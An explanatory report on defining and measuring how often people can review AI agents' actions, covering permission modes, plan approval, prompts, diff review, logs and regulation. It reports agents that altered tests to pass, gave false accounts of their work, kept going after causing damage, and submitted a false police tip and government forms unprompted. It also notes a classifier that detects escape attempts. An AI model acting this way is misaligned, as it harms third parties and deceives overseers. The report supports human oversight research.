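# Defining and Measuring Human Checkpoint Density in AI Agent Workflows

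## Agent runs, human checkpoints and a worked example

Human checkpoint density measures how often a person can review an AI agent's work while there is still time to change it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A single assignment can take hundreds of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible when the sequence is long, and recommends that people make decisions at "defined intervention points" instead. Density describes how frequent these points are. The measure has no standard definition, and several of the terms it depends on have competing meanings.

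### The agent loop

Even the term "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes this and instead describes features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, reports the same difficulty. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, a definition that can be applied to usage data.

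Most current agents are language models running in a loop. Anthropic describes this loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents with the same software that underlies its coding agent, Claude Code. The model receives an instruction and a description of the available tools. It replies with text, requests to use tools, or both. The surrounding software runs each requested tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

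Each use of a tool is a tool call. In the documentation's example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent makes five tool calls: it runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. It then reports that the tests pass. The model only requests each call, and other software carries it out. That software can therefore hold a request, show it to a person for approval, and run it only if the person agrees. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach.

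People usually count an agent's "actions" by its tool calls, partly because these are easy to find in the records. But the amount of work in a tool call varies widely. Reading one short file is one call, and so is running a script that rewrites a thousand files.

A turn is the period from when an agent starts working to when it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic measured turns this way in its usage study, but its SDK documentation and GitHub's Copilot agent documentation use the word more narrowly, for one pass through the loop. The test-fixing job is therefore one turn in the study's sense and four in the documentation's, because it took three passes with tool calls and a final pass with only text. A "per turn" figure means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

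A run is all the work an agent does on one assignment, from the first instruction to the final acceptance, and may include many turns. Runs are harder to observe than tool calls. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' agents send to its models. A company in that position can count millions of tool calls without being able to tell how many occurred between one human check and the next.

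Subagents also make actions harder to count. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job. IMDA, for example, describes a supervising agent that calls specialist agents as if they were tools. In Anthropic's SDK, a subagent returns only its final response to the agent that started it, so fifty tool calls by a subagent can appear as one call in the main agent's history. Anyone who reports an action count therefore has to say whether it includes the subagents' calls.

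How often an agent stops for a person depends heavily on its permission mode, the setting that determines which actions it may take without asking. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists several modes. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. A mode for accepting edits lets it change files in the working folder without asking. In plan mode, it investigates and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. In auto mode, a second AI model does the reviewing. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for most subscribers from August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

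Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, splits the same choice into two settings: a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically reach, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. One policy lets the agent work freely inside the sandbox and requires approval only for actions that go beyond it, while another never requires approval. Users can also send eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent. The same agent with the same assignment might stop for a person dozens of times or not at all, depending on settings chosen before the run.

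### What counts as a human checkpoint

Software engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved state that a program can return to. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code creates one each time the user sends a prompt that starts a turn. LangGraph, a software library for building agents, saves one after every step. In an example from LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, a process with two working steps produces four checkpoints, none of which involves a person. A log with many such checkpoints may therefore come from a run that nobody watched.

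The two meanings are related. A run that waits an hour for someone's decision has to be able to resume where it stopped, and LangGraph needs the saved state for that. A saved state can also help a person undo some of what an agent did. Claude Code's rewind function restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools. According to Anthropic, it does not restore files that shell commands changed, or most edits by subagents. It therefore would not reverse a database migration run from the command line.

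A human checkpoint is a point in a run at which a person sees something and can stop, change or undo the work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the system pauses the action, shows a reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The pause may occur because the application's designers required it, the agent was uncertain and asked, or the software coordinating the agents detected odd behavior or mounting costs. An automated review does not count as a human checkpoint, however good it is, because no person sees anything.

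A person's power to change an outcome matters as much as their ability to see it. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange is notification rather than control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software releases, where a checkpoint placed after an irreversible deployment can only document the result. Such a message might look just like a checkpoint in a log, but whether it is one depends on what the person could still do when they received it, which the log may not show.

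*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines a checkpoint more narrowly, as a fixed pause that occurs at a predetermined step whatever the agent has produced. It calls a pause that depends on conditions an escalation. The stage boundaries in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) fit this narrower definition. An agent works through five stages of improving a machine-learning model, and at the end of each an engineer can approve continuation, ask for modifications or end the session. Fixed pauses can be counted from the design, before the agent runs. But counting only these would leave out a user who watches the screen, sees the agent going wrong and stops it. The broader definition includes that user but requires a record of what happened during the run.

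Checkpoints also differ in what they let a person stop. A gate is a checkpoint that holds an action back until a person decides. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts approval before execution with review afterward, in which the agent acts first and a person inspects the results before the work is committed or continues. Approval before execution is a gate, while review afterward is still a checkpoint provided the reviewer can have the work changed or undone.

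An intervention is an act by a person that changes the course of the run, such as a refusal, a correction or an interruption. Approving a request does not change the course, so a run with fifty approvals and no refusals could have fifty checkpoints and no interventions. Published work does not always distinguish interventions from checkpoints. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives the number of steps that agents take before they require "human intervention", but uses the phrase for any need for a person. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of an AI system used on financial software, is closer to the definition above because it counts the occasions on which a person had to steer, correct or guide the work.

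### Density as a fraction

With these terms in place, checkpoint density is a simple fraction:

density = number of human checkpoints ÷ amount of agent work

The numerator depends on which events count as checkpoints, and the denominator depends on what counts as work. There are at least three reasonable measures of work: tool calls, clock time and consequential operations. A consequential operation is an action that is hard to undo or that affects people or systems outside the agent's workspace. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions (permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments) would all qualify. Inverting the fraction gives the average amount of work per checkpoint. A gap is the stretch between one checkpoint and the next, and the average can be low even when one gap is very long.

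Nobody has settled which version is right. Zhu and Cai want every agent evaluation to report "intervention frequency", but they do not specify a unit. Published figures use different units. Anthropic reports interventions per session, which fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 among its own staff between August and December 2025. The survey of production agents counts steps, and the finance case study counts interventions per request.

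The choice of denominator can change a comparison, as the finance study's figures illustrate. People intervened an average of 3 times per request on a platform for executing pricing and 2.6 times on a codebase for negotiating client deals. Each request took an average of 6.7 cycles of work for pricing and 9.4 for deals, counting cycles by both the system and people. Dividing the averages gives roughly 0.45 interventions per cycle for pricing and 0.28 for deals. People therefore intervened about 15 percent more often on the pricing platform when counted by request, but about 60 percent more often when counted by cycle. These are interventions rather than checkpoints, and a ratio of averages is a crude statistic, but the same problem applies to measuring checkpoint density.

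Instead of counting checkpoints, one can sort deployments into levels. IMDA distinguishes four: a person reviews and approves every action, the agent needs approval at "significant" steps, the agent needs approval at "critical" steps, or a person only observes while the agent works. These levels help describe how an organization means to supervise an agent, but they are less useful for comparing particular runs. Two agents that both need approval at critical steps may request it at very different rates, depending on the job and on what each organization considers critical.

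### The example run

The run in the table is invented. An agent migrates a database and deploys a service, which takes 240 minutes and 400 tool calls. Twelve of the calls are consequential operations, which might include deleting an old table or switching live traffic to the new service.

| Minute | What happens | Human checkpoints | Consequential operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | User approves the agent's plan | 1 | 0 |
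| 8 to 65 | A permission prompt every 3 minutes; user approves 19 and refuses 1 | 20 | 2, both approved by prompt |
| Between 65 and 90 | Agent works with nobody looking | 0 | 1, unseen |
| 90 | User interrupts the agent | 1 | 0 |
| Between 90 and 240 | Agent works with nobody looking | 0 | 9, unseen |
| 240 | User reviews the diff, a line-by-line list of changes to the code | 1 | 0 |
| **Whole run** | **400 tool calls in 240 minutes** | **23** | **12** |

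"Unseen" means no person saw the operation before or while it ran. Most of the last 300 tool calls were also unseen, in the long stretch after minute 90.

The plan approval and the 20 permission prompts are gates, since the agent could not proceed until the user answered. Only one of the 20 answers, the refusal, was an intervention. The interruption at minute 90 was also an intervention. Although unscheduled, it counts as a checkpoint because the user saw the work in progress and could redirect it. A stricter definition that counted only fixed pauses would exclude it.

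An abrupt end to the prompts, like the one at minute 65, is plausible. In Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command can include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. After that, the user no longer receives routine requests.

The diff review is a checkpoint because the user can still reject the code and have it changed. It is less clear that the review gives the user control over the database and the deployed service, because all twelve consequential operations have run by minute 240 and rejecting a diff does not restore a deleted table.

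The next day, someone reads 10 entries from the agent's log. This reading does not count as one of the 23 checkpoints because the run ended when the user accepted the work.

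## Five kinds of human checkpoint and what each lets a person stop

Approving a plan and approving a shell command each add one to the count of 23 checkpoints in the example run, but the user sees different things at each and can prevent different mistakes. Most human checks on agents fall into five kinds. The table gives each kind's usual behavior, which an agent's settings can change.

| Kind of check | What the person sees | When it comes | If nobody answers |
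|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A description of the intended work | Before any of that work | The agent waits |
| Permission prompt | One requested action, usually a command | Just before the action | The action waits, unless the software sets a time limit |
| Diff review | Line-by-line changes to files | After the edits, usually before they join the main code | The edits stay unmerged; other effects stand |
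| Milestone sign-off | The results of a finished stage | Between two stages | The next stage does not start |
| Log inspection | A record of past actions | Usually after their effects | Nothing changes |

Much of the evidence on how these checks fail comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, who analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often checks fail. Two other studies relied on developers who volunteered to describe their own habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September.

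### Plan approval

At plan approval, the agent has not yet changed anything, and the user can accept, edit or reject its proposal with a few sentences. This makes it the easiest point at which to correct a misunderstanding. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65 percent said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 percent cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach. A clear plan can expose either problem at this stage.

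The details that cause damage often do not exist when the user reads the plan. In the example run, the plan might include the line "delete the old sessions table after copying its contents." That line stays correct even if the agent later types the wrong table name or runs the command on the live database instead of a test copy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a single command argument can have disproportionately large consequences. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a stray file named "~". A plan to do this would have looked harmless, but the agent did not mark the character as literal text, so the shell read it as shorthand for the user's home directory and the command deleted the whole directory.

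A plan may also go out of date because the agent discovers something unexpected, or the agent may lose track of what the user agreed to. In 28 of the 290 reports, the software dropped the user's instructions from the model's working context when it compressed a long session. Approving a plan does not stop any particular action unless something checks later actions against the plan. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, 59 percent wanted it to stop and ask when it departed from the plan, compared with 34 percent of the other developers.

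### Permission prompts

A permission prompt shows the user the command just before it runs. If the user refuses, the command has no effect. This is the natural place to catch a wrong argument, such as the wrong table name, because the argument is visible in the command. But the user has to be able to tell what the command will do.

People often cannot tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program. If the project includes a malicious component, its script could read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and change the command line's settings during the build. The prompt shows only the build command. Similarly, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains. The researchers judged that uninformative prompts contributed to 31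 of the 290 reports.

The proposed remedy is to ask the user about a command's effects. YoloFS does this with a file system that sits between the agent and the user's files. In the build example, YoloFS lets the command start, then stops the script when it tries to open the private key and asks the user whether to allow that. Most people can answer that question, even if they could not have predicted that the build would try to read the key.

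Developers try to match their attention to the risk. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully and 33.6 percent said they skim them. But 76.6 percent check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. This is sensible if the danger is visible in the request, but it offers little protection against a build command that deletes files as a side effect.

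Refusing a request can also achieve less than the user expects, because a refusal blocks only one action. If a user refuses a command that deletes a file, the agent may still be able to delete it with a few lines of Python. A user who wants to rule out the result may need to say so. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

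### Diff review

A reviewer can reject the changes in a diff, ask for different ones or restore an earlier version. Unlike a plan or a prompt, a diff shows the finished product, so it can reveal faults that nobody could have seen in advance. For example, a reviewer who reads the diff can see that an agent altered a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program, as some of the agents in the file-system reports did.

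A diff shows changes only to files tracked by version control. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git does not record changes to files outside the project's repository, or to files the user has told it to ignore, which often hold sensitive information. This gap matters because in 42 percent of the cases they could classify, the harm reached beyond the project. Reading a secret does not appear in a diff either, because it changes no file.

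In the example run, the diff at minute 240 would include the migration script but not the database itself. If the script wrongly deleted a row, the diff would look the same as if everything had worked. To find the missing row, the user would have to query the database or compare it with a backup.

Even so, developers seem to rely on reviewing changes more than on any other check. Of the 115 people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73.9 percent review the agent's changes manually. In the other survey, 55 percent had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or spanned many files, and 51 percent found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

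Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's other actions carefully. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve seven types of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who specifically inspected diffs were somewhat less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review, though they may simply be more careful people. A run with thorough code review may still have had very little review of the agent's other actions, and a single checkpoint total would not show this.

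### Milestone sign-off

The stage boundaries in the A-MLE system are milestones because a person decides at each one whether the next stage may begin. The example run has no milestones, but an obvious place for one would be after the agent had tried the migration on a copy of the database and before it touched the live one. The user could compare the row counts before and after, look at the test results, and then decide whether the agent may migrate the live database.

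Milestones help catch errors that accumulate, because an early mistake can spread through everything that follows and force the agent to start again. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. This preference does not necessarily mean that people catch more errors that way.

If the sign-off in the example run came after the live migration instead, the user could still stop the deployment that follows, but recovering the data would depend on having a backup.

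A milestone also usually depends on the agent's own account of its work, and that account may be wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 percent of developers often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. In the file-system reports where the researchers could tell how the agent had responded to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account in 11 percent. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as tests run by a separate system. Even good evidence may miss a small fault. If one command in a hundred deleted the wrong row, the totals in a stage report could still look right.

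### Log inspection

A log records the agent's tool calls and their results. It can show actions that leave no trace in the code, such as a message the agent sent, a row it deleted or a password file it opened. But like a permission prompt, a log entry for `cargo build` does not list every file that the build touched. And if the agent can write to where the log is stored, it can damage the log. Zhong and colleagues raise this problem for Git, which keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

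It is unclear how many developers read logs. In one survey, 67 percent said they check the agent's reasoning trace, logs or sequence of actions. In the other, only 20 percent said they log or audit agent actions. The questions were different, and glancing at a trace during a task takes much less effort than auditing a stored record. Of the developers who answered the permission questions, 57.9 percent wanted persistent information or audit logs.

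The main limitation of log inspection is that it can happen long after the agent has acted. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out the form, saying it might have information about one of the cases. The police did not know until Anthropic told them. CBS News, in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), dates that notice to October 7, 81 days after the submission. Neither outlet reports when Anthropic first discovered the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much came after.

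When the police looked, they found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached them. The spam marking limited the harm, but no person had checked the tip before the agent sent it. After 81 days, people could only discard the tip and try to prevent another. A permission prompt before the submission would have shown someone the false statement while they could still stop it.

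Fortune describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. A stopping point that relies on the model to stop itself is not a gate, because nothing outside the model blocks the action.

Reading a log counts as a human checkpoint only if the agent is still working and the reader can stop it.

### Four tests for what counts

These failures suggest four tests for whether an event in a run should count as a human checkpoint.

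**A human decides.** Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a second AI model cannot fully take over this role. The model has to judge the action against the user's request, which is often vague, and some of the necessary context exists only in the user's head. An attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text may also be able to mislead the reviewing model. They also argue from practice that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 production systems they examined asked users to approve actions at runtime, and they found none that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This second argument is weaker now that Claude Code starts most subscribers in a mode where a model reviews actions. But the test does not require people to be better judges than models, because checkpoint density measures only human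 review.

**The person can still prevent or reverse the effect.** A person can easily reject an edit in a workspace but can't make someone forget a leaked password. Among the file-system cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31 percent were easy to recover from, 29 percent took substantial effort, and 40 percent involved some permanent loss. A change should therefore count as reversible only if someone has a backup or another working remedy.

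Software can sometimes make otherwise irreversible effects reversible. YoloFS keeps the agent's file changes in a holding area, while the agent works as though they had already taken effect. The user can then review what actually changed before committing it. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. This approach works for files, but it would not recall a sent email or restore a row in a remote database.

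**The person has enough information to recognize a problem.** *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general condition of human oversight, because people can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have the control to act on it. Someone who approves a script they don't understand has only the control. Knowing that agents can be dangerous does not seem to help much. Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more actions.

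**The person has the authority and the time to say no.** Gaube and colleagues warn about an illusion of control, where an organization makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. For example, an engineer may have to sign off on a release but not be allowed to delay it. A deadline can have a similar effect on someone with full authority. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview about having three hours to deliver some work, reading none of the code, testing that it ran and shipping it.

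The first two tests are easier to apply because logs usually record whether a person answered and whether the action had already run. What the person understood and whether they could have refused are rarely logged, so a practical count might use the first two tests to decide which events to include, then investigate the other two separately.

### Hard cases

An agent's **clarifying question** passes the tests for the matter it raises. If the agent asks which of two databases it should migrate, a person decides before the migration takes effect. Zhu and Cai treat both these questions and requests for approval as escalation from the agent to a person. But the user may see only the question. Someone asked what to name a new column has not reviewed the command that will delete the old table. It makes sense to count these questions but label them separately from approvals.

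An **interruption** lets the user control only the rest of the run. The interruption at minute 90 came too late to prevent the consequential operation that had run unseen shortly before. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of the permission respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Closing a laptop also stops some agents, but it is not a checkpoint if the user was not looking at the work.

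**Passive watching** is harder to count. A user who follows the output can intervene at any moment. Counting each visible tool call as a checkpoint would give a watched run of 400 calls 400 checkpoints, including calls that finished before the user could have read them. Counting interruptions alone would make a run that went well seem less supervised than one that went badly, even if the user watched both equally closely. It is probably best to count only interruptions as checkpoints and record watched time separately. Watched time still needs evidence that someone was there. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, which is much stronger evidence than an open window on a second monitor.

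An **approval that passes by timeout** does not count as a human checkpoint, because nobody made a decision. If a prompt waits ten minutes and then lets the action run, the log entry might look just like a person's approval, so the software needs to record who or what gave the answer. A prompt that refuses the action after ten minutes is much safer, but it is not a human checkpoint either if no person saw it.

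An **automated reviewer** fails the first test, although it may create a checkpoint by bringing in a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Neither the automatic block nor the many actions the classifier allows count as human checkpoints. If the person who receives the alert then decides whether the task may resume, that decision is a human checkpoint.

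### Should only gates count?

On a strict view, only gates should count as checkpoints, because a gate that works as designed guarantees that the action did not run before someone answered, whether or not anyone was watching. Gates are also easy to find in a log. It is much harder to establish that someone could have intervened, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control. The strict view is most convincing for irreversible actions. Monitoring could not have stopped the false tip once it had reached the police website.

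The usual objection is that people approve without looking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. A gate guarantees that someone answers, but not that they think about the answer first. Someone who holds the strict view can reply that inattention is a problem for every kind of check, and that a gate at least guarantees an opportunity to pay attention.

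On the broad view, a checkpoint is any point where a person sees the work and can intervene. This is closer to how Gaube and colleagues define human oversight, which combines monitoring a system with intervening when necessary. It also fits the mistakes that developers correct. Only 34 percent said they step in because an agent is about to run a risky or destructive command, about half as many as step in over a misunderstanding or a wrong direction. A user may have to watch several steps to see that an agent is heading the wrong way, and each of those steps might look fine in a prompt.

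The broad view also gives more weight to review after the fact when the work is reversible. Someone reviewing the staged changes in YoloFS can see what actually changed in the files, which is more than they would learn from approving each command in advance. Across 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as under ordinary controls and interacted with the user less. A count of gates would fall even though the user had better information. The strict view can partly account for this by counting the final commit as a gate, but a decision about hundreds of changes would then count the same as a decision about a single command.

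In the example run, the two views give similar totals, with 21 checkpoints if only gates count and 23 if the interruption and the diff review are included. But the last gate is at minute 65, so the final 175 minutes have no checkpoints on the strict view and two on the broad view. Publishing the number of gates alongside the total would let readers apply either view.

### Article 14 and the Singapore Consensus

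The European Union's AI Act leans toward the broad view, though it does not settle the question. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and critical infrastructure. As Gaube and colleagues explain, it requires people to oversee these systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, but the article does not generally require anyone to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some law enforcement and border uses can be exempt. An ordinary coding agent that migrates a database would usually fall outside Article 14.

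Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk obligations, including Article 14, would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The date for a particular system therefore depends on its type and on the outcome of that proposal.

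The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but its companion report deals with agents directly. It recommends that organizations match human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The methods it accepts include approval before an action, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Developers should enable agents to pause and request human input, and organizations may relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. When an agent passes work to subagents, whoever operates the coordinating software should oversee the whole chain. The companion report also draws on IMDA's four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and user-set boundaries. An organization could satisfy all of this with two checkpoints in a run or with two hundred, depending on how many of the agent's actions it considers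 high-stakes.

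## Checkpoints written into a system and checkpoints that happen

Checkpoint density can describe how a system is designed or how people use it. Designed density counts the checkpoints that an agent's code and settings call for. Realized density counts the checkpoints where a person saw the work and could act on it.

Suppose the user in the example run had chosen settings that prompted for permission every three minutes until the end. The design would contain 80 checkpoints: the plan approval, 78 prompts and the diff review. Only 22 of these happened, because the prompts stopped at minute 65. The interruption at minute 90 brings the total to 23, although it was not part of the design. Users can therefore remove checkpoints from a design and add their own.

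### Reading density from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score agents by reading their orchestration code, the software that passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. Because the agent doesn't run, the assessment takes few resources and the agent can't do any damage. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents.

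They scored each of five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern the agent's possible impact: which actions it can take and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: how the software arranges interactions between agents, whether a person is in the loop, and whether anyone can observe the system.

The human-in-the-loop attribute is the closest to checkpoint density. AutoGen sets it with one parameter that has three values. With "always", the agent requests human input after every step, and with "never" it makes no requests. With "terminate", it consults the user only about ending the work, so the density depends on how long the agent works before it stops.

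Three researchers scored ten applications. Seven had the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, one the middle rating and two the lowest. The raters agreed fairly well on this attribute, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.65. For the actions an agent can take, kappa was 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools. This disagreement is a problem for any density measured per consequential operation, since that measure depends on knowing which actions are possible.

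Even a clear setting may not show how often a human is consulted. An AutoGen agent set to "always" can continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. An agent that consults its user regularly may also direct subagents that never consult anyone. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on the actions involved. Both agents have a human in the loop, but their checkpoint densities would be very different.

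Running the agents would reveal unexpected behavior, responses to users, and the effects of the agents' actions on their surroundings, any of which could change how much work an agent does between checkpoints. But code inspection does show the influence of defaults. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, though Composio consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protective container.

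### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | User's means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
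| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Approve any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | Give feedback, pause the agent or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until something blocks it | Supply credentials, resolve failures, approve consequential actions |
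| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read activity logs or shut the agent off |

These levels help distinguish checkpoints that look alike, though like IMDA's, they do not determine a density. In the running example, an agent writes a plan for a research report at both level 3 and level 4. At level 3 it waits for the user's feedback, so the plan is a gate. At level 4 it displays the plan and continues, and the user may never read it.

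Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. An agent could therefore send every request to an approver, as level 4 describes, and still have no human checkpoints. Anyone who converts these levels into human checkpoint density has to find out whether a person or an agent fills the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels to rate the risks of agents that organizations build for themselves.

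Feng and colleagues argue that code inspection misses the nature of the interaction between user and agent, and propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to do so. This evaluation requires running the agent, but it does not measure realized density, because an agent in use may have more or less human involvement than it needs.

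### What developers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent edition, covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. The team compiled it from public documents and correspondence with developers. They tried some of the interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved. The Index is therefore evidence about designed density, and mostly about what companies choose to publish.

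Approval requirements differ by product type. Three of the 30 agents, all developer or command-line tools, require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents require it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and making payments. Five agents offer a watch mode for critical actions. Another five, including the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give users no easy way to intervene once a task has started.

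Human involvement in business-process agents often comes before the run. A person sets up the triggers, permitted actions and guardrails, and then an event such as a new email starts the agent. The researchers identified six platforms whose deployed agents can run without anyone involved in the task itself. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default when a user creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Counting the checkpoints in the setup process would not show how many occur in each run.

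Monitoring is also uneven. Ten agents provide detailed traces of their actions, six summarize their reasoning without detailed traces, and twelve provide no usage monitoring or only warn users when they reach a usage limit. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that work autonomously have no documented way to do so, though some may have an undocumented one. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the researchers' entries.

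### How saved rules remove prompts

Even accurate documentation describes only the settings users start with. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. But Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt.

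Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with almost no limits in the first case, and about half did in the second.

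The rule `Bash(python:*)` covers commands that start with `python`, so a user who accepts it approves future scripts without seeing them. Each later command that matches the rule runs without the prompt it would otherwise have triggered.

If every prompt in the example run concerned a Python command, adding this rule at minute 65 would remove the remaining 58 prompts. If the user saved the rule in their personal settings, it would also remove all 78 prompts from each later run like this one. After two more such runs, the rule would have removed 214 prompts in total, though the user might think of it as one decision about Python made months ago.

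Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This counts anyone who had done either even once, so it doesn't measure how many prompts were skipped. A more informative figure is that 25 percent of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. But if people tend to bypass prompts for long jobs, those sessions could contain far more than a quarter of the agents' work.

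These figures come from one product, and Anthropic published them to argue for replacing routine prompts with automated review. They are still good evidence that designed density can be much higher than realized density. Someone who read only the default settings would have expected a prompt before every shell command, but a quarter of sessions began without any.

### A classifier as the default approver

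From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews requests and allows or blocks them. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

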